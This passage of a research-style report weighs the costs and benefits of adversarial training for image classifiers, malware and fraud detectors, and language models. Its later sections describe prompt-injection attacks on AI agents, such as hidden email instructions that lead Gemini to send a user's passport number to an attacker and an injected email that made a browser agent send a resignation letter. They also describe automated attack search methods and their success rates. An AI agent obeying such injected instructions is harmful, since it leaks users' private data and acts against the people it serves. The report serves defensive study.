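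A developer can use the formula to decide how to divide a given amount of computation between network size and training data. It implies that a developer with ten times as much computation should use a network about three times as large and about three times as many images. The previous record-holding network was too large and was trained on too little data. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size and improved robust accuracy by about 1 point.

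But the formula also predicts a limit. For ideal images, E, the loss that scale can't remove, is 0.48. After 10²⁵ operations, thousands of times the computation of Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, the predicted loss is 0.53, and E makes up about nine-tenths of it. The limit on accuracy is about 90%. Human performance is also about 90%, and they estimate that reaching it would take 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years of work for 25,000 leading GPUs.

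Three of the researchers also labeled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best model. Assuming people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy across the full test set was 90.46%. To find out why humans don't do better, the researchers checked the images and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the object named by the label, and that some showed a different one. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and human accuracy to 96.46%. Part of the apparent limit therefore comes from the test, because an attack can change a small, blurry horse so much that a person would call it a different animal.

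Three people are a small sample, and the projection covers a billionfold increase in computation on a single dataset. The two studies differ on how fast accuracy grows, but both conclude that developers need better training methods as well as more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues would also change the attacks used for testing to produce only images that still fit their labels.

### The accuracy given up

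Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean accuracy but not that of an ordinary model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 out of 255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4 out of 255 on ImageNet.

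| Dataset | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model | Average loss with the same network design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% | 8.5 points |

The last column averages the results for all robust models for which Bunzel found an ordinary model of exactly the same design. It better estimates how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models often use different designs. But a company should compare a robust model with the ordinary model it would otherwise use. On CIFAR-10, the robust model could have an error rate of 6.4% instead of 0.5%, or 59,000 more mistakes per million unattacked images.

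The records may be slightly out of date, because the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first on CIFAR-10 and a different group's model first on ImageNet. The top models in Bunzel's ranking use the same network designs with MeanSparse added, so the two rankings may come from different versions of the leaderboard. Pan and Yao also warn that training on hundreds of millions of synthetic images may inflate robustness scores if some of those images closely resemble the test images.

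Accuracy falls because ordinary networks rely partly on faint patterns that usually go with the right answer. For example, a network might recognise cats partly by a fine texture in their fur. An attacker can change that texture without visibly changing the cat, so a robust network has to ignore it, even though it would help with ordinary photographs.

Developers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, a common training loss, adds a penalty for changing the answer under attack to the loss on the clean image, and the developer sets the penalty's weight. MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and has a clean accuracy of 95.23% on CIFAR-10, the highest among the robust models Bunzel compared under this pixel limit. But the operator has to run both classifiers.

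The loss of accuracy is also smaller against a weaker attacker. Under a fairly tight limit on the combined size of all pixel changes, the most robust CIFAR-10 model has 95.51% clean accuracy and 87.28% robust accuracy. A company that expects only small changes can therefore give up less accuracy, but it has less protection if attackers make larger ones.

### Choosing cheaper hardware

A developer can also try to save money on GPUs. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Cheapest*, report that Nvidia's L4 costs 75% less than the older V100 and gives models a 20% longer "survival time" under attack. (The rental prices they list, $0.81 and $2.55 an hour, differ by 68%.)

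Survival time is an estimate of how long an attack runs before the model makes a mistake. Meyers and colleagues ran 1,000 training trials for each combination of GPU and dataset, varying the training settings. In each trial, they attacked 100 images with FGSM and recorded how long the attack took and how many images the model got wrong. They then fitted the kind of statistical model engineers use to predict when machine parts will fail. If an attack takes 10 milliseconds to succeed against a model on a V100, it would take about 12 on an L4.

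A longer survival time does not mean the model resists more attacks. Accuracy under attack fell to random guessing (10% for CIFAR-10) on every GPU. Survival time depended strongly on how quickly the model answered, and the L4 moves data at only a third of the V100's speed, so the attacks may simply have run more slowly on it. If so, a white-box attacker could copy the model to a faster machine. The L4 tests also used an additional defence that reduces the detail in each image, which may have affected the result. Meyers and colleagues don't describe any adversarial training, so their results don't show which GPU is best for it.

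The study suggests that the choice of GPU makes little difference to accuracy, so a developer can choose by the price of a complete training run. At these rates, the L4 is cheaper only if a run takes less than about 3.1 times as long as it does on the V100.

For many image classifiers, engineering time may cost more than GPU time. Debenedetti and colleagues needed more than 16 days on four V100s to train one large network with ten attack steps. At $2.55 an hour for each GPU, that comes to about $3,900. Three working days from an engineer who costs $400,000 a year would cost more.

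### Data, tuning and retraining

Engineers may need much longer than three days to get adversarial training to work well. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published model with 63.58% robust accuracy. They followed the paper, studied its code and checked their settings, but reached only 59.92%. By their formula, no realistic amount of extra computation would make up the difference. They suspect that some of the best methods depend on small details of the training setup, which a company would have to rediscover for its own data.

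More data can be another expense. Synthetic images cost little to make compared with training on them, and a developer can reuse them, but they have to be realistic. Researchers can use existing image generators for CIFAR-10, but a company that classifies X-rays of a rare disease may have too few examples to train a good generator. It would then have to pay doctors to label more real X-rays.

An adversarially trained network takes no more computation to run than an ordinary network of the same size. But developers often choose larger networks for robustness, and these need more computation for every prediction. The largest network in Debenedetti and colleagues' study needs about seven times as many operations per image as the smallest. According to Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, a developer can halve the size of the network and keep the same loss by training on more images, which adds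 only about 10% to the training computation. The extra training is worthwhile for a model that will make millions of predictions.

Most of these costs recur with every update. The robustness premium is the extra cost of building and maintaining a robust model instead of an ordinary one. Suppose a company retrains its model every quarter, and ordinary training costs $10,000 each time, or $40,000 a year. Adversarial training with ten attack steps, at 9 times the cost, would raise the annual bill to $360,000, a premium of $320,000. A single-step method, at 2.6 times the cost, would raise it to $104,000, a premium of $64,000. Neither figure includes the engineers' time, the tests after each update or the extra mistakes on ordinary inputs.

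## Does adversarial training stop the attacks that image, malware and fraud models face?

Adversarial training can stop these attacks if the developer trains on changes that attackers can actually make. In laboratory tests, malware detectors trained on realistic attacks resisted most attacks of the same kind, while training on changes generated by PGD barely helped. Very little of this evidence comes from products in use.

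### Altering numbers and altering things

PGD directly changes the numbers that a model receives. This is realistic for image files, because any set of pixel values is still an image. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore a reasonable guide to how well a model resists someone who uploads altered image files and stays within the limit ε.

A malware author has to change a program so that it still runs and does its damage. The detector converts the program into numbers, called features, such as its size or how often each byte value occurs. PGD changes the features directly, so it may produce a combination that no working program has. Researchers call this a feature-space attack, and call the malware author's changes to the program a problem-space attack.

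A network traffic detector, for example, might record the bytes sent, the number of connections and the bytes per connection. If a computer sends 6,000 bytes over 3 connections, the last figure must be 2,000. PGD treats the three figures as independent and might change them to 6,100, 2.9 and 1,950, which no computer could send. Payment data have similar rules. A thief can choose the amount of the next purchase but can't change how long the account has existed.

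Physical attacks face other constraints. The designers of a printed patch for fooling face recognition, one of the cases Raff and colleagues reviewed, found that it worked much less well on other recognition models. The sound that fooled a voice-verification system seemed to need a room of known size and a fixed distance to the microphone. But a patch can change pixels by far more than the limit used in PGD training, as can the crops and masks on phishing pages.

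A buyer who reads a robustness claim should therefore ask what the testers changed. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of attacks on malware detectors, distinguishes the two kinds of test. In one, the researchers altered only the list of system calls that the detector reads. In the other, they modified the malware itself and ran it again to see whether it still worked and still escaped detection.

### Can cheap attacks prepare a model for realistic ones?

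Realistic attacks take longer to generate, so developers would like to train on unrealistic ones. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works on seven datasets across three domains. In each domain, they trained one model on an unrealistic attack and another on a realistic one, then tested both against realistic attacks.

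For text, the low-compute attack misspelt words, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while the realistic one replaced words with synonyms, such as "faintly" for "poorly". For traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the low-compute attack was PGD and the realistic one was FENCE. Like PGD, FENCE follows gradients, but it adjusts related features together so the traffic remains possible. For Windows malware, the realistic attack, AIMED, made random edits to a program, ran each version in an isolated environment to check that it still worked, and built on the most successful versions.

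| Domain | Robust accuracy of ordinary model | After training on cheap attack | After training on realistic attack | Time per realistic example (cheap = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 7.9 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% | 4.7 |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% | 22,650 |

PGD training protected the botnet detector as well as realistic training did, and it reduced performance on ordinary traffic slightly less. Training on misspellings gave the text model some protection. PGD training gave the malware detector almost no protection. A faster substitute would have helped most there, because at the speeds that Dyrmishi and colleagues measured, generating 1,500 examples takes 19 hours with AIMED and 3 seconds with PGD.

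The results depend on whether the low-compute attack finds the same weaknesses as the realistic one. In the botnet tests, both attacks mainly changed the number of bytes sent from port 443, which botnets often use. Once PGD training had corrected the model's reliance on that number, FENCE couldn't exploit it either. In the malware tests, PGD made tiny changes to nearly all of the 24,222 features. AIMED changed 266 features in every file, left others unchanged, and moved files much further from their original values.

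Dyrmishi and colleagues also compared the directions of the changes, using a score of 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. PGD scored 0.39 against AIMED, but between 0.88 and 0.97 against FENCE. The misspellings scored about 0.9 against the synonyms and still gave only partial protection, so a similar direction is not enough. The synonyms also reached a wider range of the model's weak points, including some that the misspellings left untouched.

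The malware comparison has a weakness because PGD needs gradients and the detector, a random forest (a collection of decision trees), has none. The PGD examples therefore came from a separate neural network, and this mismatch could partly explain why training on them failed. But training on examples from MoEvA2, a less compute-intensive attack that uses no gradients, also failed, even when the examples followed known rules about the features. Robust accuracy after that training was 75.8%.

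Training on four times as many quickly generated misspellings or altered malware features left the models about as vulnerable as before. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if quickly generated examples bring no improvement on a small scale, no budget will make them work. That is a broad rule to draw from two domains, but it suggests a sensible first test. A developer could train on a few thousand of these examples and then try 100 realistic attacks. The attacks would take about 75 minutes at AIMED's speed.

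### Training on feasible changes to malware

Two later studies trained malware detectors on attacks that preserve what the malware does. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, used a type of model from a commercial antivirus product. The model's input is a report of what a program did, such as which files it opened and which commands it ran, during 150 seconds in an isolated environment.

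The researchers listed which parts of a report an attacker could change without breaking the malware. They allowed changes such as opening an extra file or renaming one that the malware creates, but not removing an action, because the program might need it. A second AI system then learned by trial and error which allowed changes fooled the detector. After each round of attacks, the researchers retrained the detector on the original and altered reports, and repeated this 15 times.

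They then trained a new attacker from scratch, because the old one's learned strategy might have missed some weaknesses. With up to 1,000 changes per report, the new attacker fooled the original detector 73.8% of the time. Training the detector on gradient-based changes reduced this only to 72.2%, but training it on feasible changes reduced it to 0%. When the attacker was allowed 2,000 changes, it fooled the detector trained on feasible changes 1.6% of the time. Because this detector was a neural network, the mismatch in Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware test can't explain why gradient-based training failed here.

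Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also define robustness in a way that fits such attacks. A model is robust to a fixed set of changes with probability p if the best possible attacker using those changes succeeds with probability 1 − p. This definition is precise, but nobody can be sure that the trained attacker is the best possible one. The 0% result therefore doesn't prove that no evasion exists, though it is strong evidence about that attacker.

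The list of changes also matters. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues excluded changes to source code, although malware writers have the source code and can remove suspicious actions. They used only three families of malware and ran them without an internet connection. They altered the reports rather than the programs, which cut the time for a full training run from about seven years to 45 hours, and checked on a few real programs that such changes were possible.

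In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues altered the programs. They trained a detector that reads a program's bytes without running it against three white-box attacks.

| Attack | Success against original detector | Success after training on the same type of attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving code and filling the gaps with instructions that do nothing | 90% | 5% |
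| Replacing instructions with equivalent ones | 26% | 6% |
| Adding bytes to the end of the file | 84% | 30% |

Creating one attacked program could take from 30 seconds to a few hours, so the researchers generated examples on more than 140 parallel workers. One pass through the training data still took between one and ten days. Training on weak versions of an attack provided most of the protection. One round of code movement took 28 seconds per program, and training on the results reduced that attack's success rate to 30%. Ten rounds took 101 seconds per program and reduced it to 9%.

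Lucas and colleagues also tried Greedy, a method that takes less compute but breaks the program by changing its most influential bytes. It provided some protection against all three attacks, so training on unrealistic examples can help malware detectors. But *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* describes Greedy training as far less effective.

Generating working examples can be difficult even with plenty of computing power. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a given piece of malware may have no working variant that fools the detector. This makes the detector harder to evade, but it also means a developer with only a few samples of a new threat can't count on turning them into a large training set.

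### False alarms and side benefits

An antivirus product that blocks harmless programs will annoy its customers, so a detector's false-alarm rate matters as well as its accuracy. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report that accuracy on unaltered files went from 99.0% to 99.1%, but they don't give a false-alarm rate. A third of their files were harmless, so the detector could wrongly flag anywhere from 0% of harmless programs, if none of the remaining errors were false alarms, to 2.7%, if all of them were.

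Lucas and colleagues avoid this problem by setting every detector's threshold to the same false-alarm rate, 0.1% of harmless files, and then measuring how much malware each one caught. The original detector caught 96.1%. After training on code movement, it caught between 95.0% and 95.5%. Out of 10,000 malicious files, it would therefore miss 450 to 500 instead of about 390. An earlier defence, which hides a quarter of a program's executable bytes from the detector, reduced the detection rate to 56%.

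Poorly chosen training attacks can do much more harm. When Lucas and colleagues trained on files with up to 5% extra bytes at the end, the detector caught only 17% of malware at the same false-alarm rate. To avoid flagging harmless files, they had to set the threshold so high that most malware scored below it, which also made evasion easier. Training on files with at most 1% extra bytes avoided this and still gave some protection when attackers added 5%. A developer should check the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate after every change to the training attacks.

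In some tests, the detector did slightly better on ordinary files after adversarial training. Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware detector rose from 90.6% to 91.2% accuracy after training on AIMED. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found a gain of 0.1 percentage points, but this may have come just from the 15 additional rounds of training, since gradient-based training brought the same gain without stopping the attacks.

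Adversarial training also changed the evidence the malware detector relied on. At first it depended heavily on which files a program touched, and attackers can easily change file names. After training it gave more weight to the commands the program ran. This might help with new malware that uses different file names, but neither study tested whether its hardened model was a better starting point for a new task.

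### Attacks left out of training

Training on one attack can help against similar ones. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' tweet experiment, training on TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, raised robust accuracy against another synonym attack, PWWS, from 18.5% to 45.0%. Lucas and colleagues found that training on one malware attack could reduce the success of others by up to 65%. A detector they trained on all three attacks resisted each almost as well as the detector specialised for that attack.

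But these attacks are similar to one another: both text attacks use synonyms, and all three malware attacks alter the bytes of a program that the researchers could first take apart. Criminals can instead "pack" a program, compressing or encrypting it so that its contents stay hidden until it runs. Raff and colleagues note that packing tools are easy to get and can defeat antivirus products without any machine learning. Lucas and colleagues excluded packed programs, so their results don't apply to one of an attacker's easiest options. A detector that monitors the program as it runs has an advantage here, because the hidden code must eventually run.

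Tsingenopoulos and colleagues warn that training on one kind of attack can even weaken a model against others. They recommend training on every change a real attacker could make, and no others. The training's usefulness therefore depends on the threat model, since any method the developer leaves out of it may still work.

### Evidence from antivirus products

Cylance, an antivirus product with a machine-learning detector, had a whitelist that kept it from flagging certain harmless programs. Raff and colleagues describe how researchers worked out what was on the list by examining the product, then copied text strings associated with the listed programs into malicious files. Cylance judged those files harmless. The malware could still do damage because it didn't have to use the strings.

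A simplified detector shows why this works. Suppose it adds 1 point for each suspicious trait, subtracts half a point for each string typical of harmless programs, and flags any file that scores above 2. A malicious file with four suspicious traits scores 4. If the attacker adds five of those strings, the score falls to 1.5 and the detector no longer flags the file.

Raff and colleagues call robust learning one of the only viable remedies in this case, and say it was reportedly part of the company's response. Attackers can keep studying their own copy of the product, so if the company removed one set of strings from the whitelist, they could look for another. The detector has to learn that adding harmless material to a malicious program doesn't make it safe, and training on malware with such additions teaches this directly. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' attacker could, among other changes,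 add entries typical of harmless programs.

A developer can also build this rule into the model. In a monotonic classifier, adding content to a file can never lower its score, so the malicious file above would still score 4 however many strings the attacker added. However, harmless strings can no longer lower a legitimate program's score either. An installer with three suspicious traits and three harmless strings would have scored 1.5 before, but would now score 3 and trigger a false alarm.

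Raff and colleagues cite no criminal use of the Cylance flaw and give no figures for how well the repaired product worked. The security company ReversingLabs reports that changes to certain features made its deep-learning detector miss malware and raise more false alarms, so the company adopted adversarial training. This is a vendor's account of its own product, so it is better evidence that companies use adversarial training than that the method works.

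Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' model came from a real product too, but they attacked it without the other checks around it. A vendor could learn much more by giving a hardened detector to a random half of its customers for several months, then comparing how much malware got through and how many harmless programs were blocked in each half.

### Protecting only the expensive mistakes

Ordinary adversarial training is meant to prevent every error, but many errors are useless to an attacker. A thief wants a bank's model to classify a fraudulent payment as legitimate and gains nothing from the opposite error. Zhang and Evans adapted robust training to focus on the harmful errors in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2018).

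The developer first fills in a cost matrix. Each entry C gives the cost if an attacker turns an input of one class into something the model puts in another. These are invented costs for a payment model:

| True class | Model's answer: legitimate | Model's answer: fraudulent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate | $0 | $5 |
| Fraudulent | $500 | $0 |

For each example, the method calculates a margin J. If J is positive, no allowed change can make the model prefer the wrong class. J comes from a mathematical proof rather than a trial attack, so a negative margin means only that the proof failed, and an attack may or may not exist. With two classes, training minimises

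$$\text{ordinary loss} + \alpha \sum_{j} \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i\in j} \ln\!\big(1 + C_j\,e^{-J_i}\big)$$

Here i is an example, j is its true class, N is the number of examples in that class, and α is the weight the developer gives to robustness. Dividing by N keeps the few frauds from being outweighed by millions of legitimate payments. At a margin of 2, the penalty is 4.2 for a fraudulent payment and 0.5 for a legitimate one, so training puts more weight on widening the margin for fraud.

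Suppose a bank tests two models on 1,000 payments of each class. A model trained for overall robustness lacks a proof for 100 payments in each class. A cost-sensitive model lacks one for 20 frauds and 300 legitimate payments. The total cost if all of these failed would be

- overall robustness: 100 × $500 + 100 × $5 = $50,500
- cost-sensitive robustness: 20 × $500 + 300 × $5 = $11,500

The second model leaves more payments unprotected, 320 instead of 200, but the potential loss is 77% lower. If nobody has a reason to make legitimate payments look fraudulent, the bank can set the $5 entry to zero. The matrix covers only attacks, but wrongly blocking ordinary customers also costs money. Those errors are counted in the ordinary loss, which weights both classes of error equally, so the bank would have to adjust that loss separately.

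Zhang and Evans tested the method on images. In one test on handwritten digits, the aim was to stop an attacker from turning a 4 into a 9. A model trained for overall robustness could not be proved safe from this attack on 10.1% of the 4s, compared with 1.0% for the cost-sensitive model. Errors on unattacked digits also fell slightly, from 3.4% to 3.0%. Another test imagined a forger who changes digits on a cheque to larger ones. The cost of each change was the square of the difference between the two digits, so turning a 1 into a 9 cost 64 times as much as turning it into a 2. The average cost fell by 58%, while errors on unattacked digits stayed at about 3.5%.

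The advantage of cost-sensitive training was usually larger when fewer kinds of error mattered, which suits fraud detection. But Zhang and Evans call their datasets and models toys, and their proofs were feasible only for small networks. On CIFAR-10, the model trained for overall robustness misclassified 31.8% of unattacked images, and the cost-sensitive versions misclassified at least 24.8%.

Their limit on the attacker is also designed for images. It allows every input number to change by the same small amount, while a thief can choose a payment's amount freely but can't alter the card's history. Dyrmishi and colleagues mention earlier work on credit fraud that uses a measure of change that accounts for how important each feature is and what human checkers look at. A bank could combine such a measure with a cost matrix, but neither study tested payment data, so the bank can't assume similar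 reductions. It would need to run test payments that a thief could make against the old and new models, and compare the money lost.

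## What does adversarial training buy for language models and agents?

Adversarial training can make a language model much harder to attack, and it usually raises the total training cost by a smaller proportion than it does for an image classifier. But attackers who can practise against the model still often succeed. Most of the evidence about products comes from their developers, who rarely separate the effect of adversarial training from that of other changes.

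### Why text changes the cost

PGD can make a pixel slightly brighter, but an attack on text has to replace whole tokens, such as "invoice" with "refund". The attacker can use the gradient to find candidate replacements, but has to try them to find out which ones work. Text also has no natural equivalent of the limit ε, because someone who sends an email can write anything in it.

Searching for attacks on a language model is slow. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds ten tokens to the end of a prompt and improves them over many iterations. Each iteration computes the gradient, uses it to pick 128 promising versions with one token changed, tests each version with a forward pass and keeps the best. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so one iteration takes about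 44 times as much as a single forward and backward pass. Developers can reduce this by storing and reusing the model's calculations for the text before the added tokens, which stays the same.

Developers also have to decide what the model should do under attack. A picture of a cat keeps the label "cat" when an attacker alters it, but for an agent that reads a malicious email, the developer needs an example of a good response, such as a summary that ignores the email's instructions.

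Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text, then train it for much less time on the behaviour they want. They usually add attacks only in the later stage, which limits this expense. If that stage costs 1% as much as pretraining and adversarial training makes it ten times as expensive, the total cost rises by about 9%. Using attacks throughout pretraining as well, at the same factor, would raise the total by 900%.

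### Three ways to generate attacks

Text search produces attacks that someone could really send, although they often look like gibberish. GCG, one such method, needs the model's weights. BEAST, another, needs only the model's outputs. It builds the text it adds to the prompt one token at a time, keeping the seven best versions and trying seven continuations of each.

A developer can avoid the search by changing the model's internal representations. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, which it transforms in every layer. These numbers can change by small amounts, so a method like PGD works again. With ten steps, training on one example would take about 11 forward and backward passes, as it does for images. No text corresponds exactly to the altered numbers, so the developer has to hope that the protection carries over to real attacks. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025),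 in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, cite research in which it did. Latent adversarial training, which they also describe, alters the numbers in the hidden layers and aims to protect against attacks the developer has no examples of.

Automated red-team models are language models that write attacks, see how the target responds and try again. Using TAP, one such method, Google needed between about 2,000 and 4,500 queries to produce its best attack in each of the tests described below. That is a lot of queries for one piece of text, but the same text can succeed in many conversations.

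| Method | Approximate work for one attack | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG, 64 iterations | 64 forward and backward passes, plus 8,192 candidate tests | Text fitted to one prompt |
| Internal changes, 10 steps | 10 forward and backward passes | Altered numbers, with no matching text |
| TAP against Gemini | 2,160 to 4,320 queries | Readable text for many conversations |

These figures come from different models and tasks, so they only roughly show how the methods compare in compute. Howe and colleagues describe methods that use internal changes as more compute-efficient than GCG, but they don't measure the difference. A developer with little computing power could train on internal changes and save the slower methods for testing.

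### How attack and defence scale

Howe and colleagues studied two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). They turned most of the models into classifiers for up to six tasks: spotting spam, judging film reviews, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the less harmful one, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. They also tested whether some Qwen2.5 models would refuse harmful requests.

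They split the computation for adversarial training into two parts:

$$C_{\text{adv}} = C_{\text{train}} + C_{\text{search}}$$

In each round, they attacked 200 examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. They raised the number of GCG iterations from 8 to 64 as the model became harder to attack. At 64 iterations, each round's search takes 12,800 forward and backward passes, plus more than 1.6 million candidate tests, while the training takes about 1,000 passes. Most of the money goes into finding attacks, so a faster search would save much more than faster training.

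On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most image classifiers. For Pythia models on the spam task, adversarial training with 0.001% of the compute used for pretraining reduced the success rate of attacks of one strength from 50% to under 10%.

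Model size alone gave less reliable protection. Before adversarial training, GCG attacks succeeded against the smallest Pythia model on nearly all film reviews and against the largest on fewer than 20%. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. During adversarial training, larger models reached the same robustness in fewer rounds, but they needed more computation in total because each round took much more.

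Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack, but their protection depended on where the attacker put the added text. When the researchers moved the added tokens from the end of the prompt to 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When they moved the tokens to the beginning, no model was reliably protected. A company that trains its spam filter only on emails with attack text at the end may therefore get a filter that fails when the text is at the beginning.

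More computation also helps attackers. Howe and colleagues found that the odds of a successful attack rise steadily with the computation κ that the attacker spends:

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

Here ρ is the attack success rate, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. If a were 0.5, an attacker who succeeded 2% of the time would succeed about 17% of the time by spending 100 times as much. So a low success rate in a test doesn't mean that an attacker who spends more will also fail.

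The researchers calculated how much an attacker must spend to keep a 2% success rate as the defender spends more on training. For every model size, this required spending grew more slowly than the defender's. If it grows with the square root of the defender's spending, for example, a defender who spends four times as much forces the attacker to spend only twice as much. An attacker who also spends four times as much would then succeed more often than before.

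Howe and colleagues conclude that attackers gain if both sides double their computation on a model of fixed size. However, larger models took more computation to attack for a given amount of adversarial training, so defenders could eventually have the advantage if that trend continues. This extrapolates from results on classifiers, and a defender also has to pay for the larger model.

The comparison also leaves out how often each side must repeat its work. The attacker's figure covers an attack on one input, while the defender's covers the whole training run. A spammer may need a new GCG search for every email, but the developer does the training only once per model. The developer loses this advantage if the attacker can find one text that works with every input.

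### Google's tests on Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google looked for that kind of reusable text. In their tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation that contains hidden instructions. The attack succeeds only if the model calls a function that sends private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker. Against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0, at least one of three attack methods succeeded on more than 70% of test examples in every setting. Building a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

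For Gemini 2.5, Google built a training set in three steps:

1. The developers created varied conversations in which the model uses tools and has access to invented private data.
2. They generated attacks with three automated methods, then used the successful ones as starting points for thousands more.
3. They produced a good response to each attack by warning the model about it, and used a classifier to remove responses that still followed the attacker's instructions.

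They fine-tuned the model on these examples and also trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good behaviour. The training examples included the email function but not the calendar function, so the calendar results show whether the protection carries over to a new tool. These are the attack success rates when the attackers could adapt to each model:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
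| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Beam Search, which adds random-looking tokens, almost stopped working, but TAP and Actor Critic, which write ordinary sentences, still succeeded often. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 weren't consistently harder to prepare than attacks on Gemini 2.0. TAP's best email attack took 2,160 queries against Gemini 2.5 and 2,700 against Gemini 2.0.

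A company that tested Gemini 2.5 only with old attacks would have badly underestimated its vulnerability. Shi and colleagues also tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5, while TAP could reach a 94.6% success rate against Gemini 2.5.

The results don't show exactly how much adversarial training contributed, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that the newer model's greater general ability made attacks in ordinary language more effective, which would hide some of the benefit. Other changes could have made it more resistant. A better test would compare two versions of Gemini 2.5, one trained with the adversarial examples and one trained without them.

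The same problem affects the evidence on ordinary ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences, which matched other leading models at the time. Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training need not noticeably harm a model's other abilities. The score rules out a serious loss, but it is weak evidence against narrower ones, such as an agent wrongly ignoring a harmless request in a colleague's email.

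Google also tested how much adversarial training adds to a cheap warning, placed after the untrusted text, that tells the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar test with TAP, when both models had the warning, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% of the time against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. For a company that already uses the warning, switching to Gemini 2.5 would stop another 46 of every 1,000 attacks. But Shi and colleagues think the warning may work less well against more complex attacks, and it could also stop the model from sharing data when the user wants it to.

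### Browser agents at OpenAI and Anthropic

A browser agent reads web pages and clicks and types for its user, so it encounters far more untrusted text than an email assistant. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the company's own browser agent. The attacker writes a malicious text and sends it to a simulator, which returns all the reasoning and actions the agent would produce after reading it. The attacker can then improve the text several times before choosing a final version.

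In one example, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox that told the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on attacks like this, prioritizing attacks that still succeed. By December 2025, it had released one such version to all Atlas users.

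OpenAI has an advantage over outsiders because its attacker can read the agent's private reasoning. But the company doesn't report how often attacks succeeded before and after the training, or what the training cost, so outsiders can't calculate how much protection it gained for what it spent. OpenAI expects that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Anthropic has published success rates for its own browser agent, Claude for Chrome. It trains Claude on simulated web pages with hidden instructions and rewards the model for recognising and refusing them. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that new safety measures had reduced attack success in the browser from 23.6% to 11.2%. For the release of Claude Opus 4.5, it tested several models with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. These are the shares of all attacks that succeeded:

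| Model | Model alone | With older safeguards | With improved safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Without safeguards, switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 would stop another 58 of every 1,000 attacks. With the improved safeguards, which include classifiers that scan incoming text, it would stop only another 5. A more robust model adds less when good filters are already in place, as with any two controls that stop some of the same attacks. The table doesn't show how much of the difference between the models comes from adversarial training.

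Neither company says in these posts how the training affected the agent's performance on ordinary tasks.

### Results from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which its designers chose because they worked on several models. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, so these are self-reported figures:

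| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
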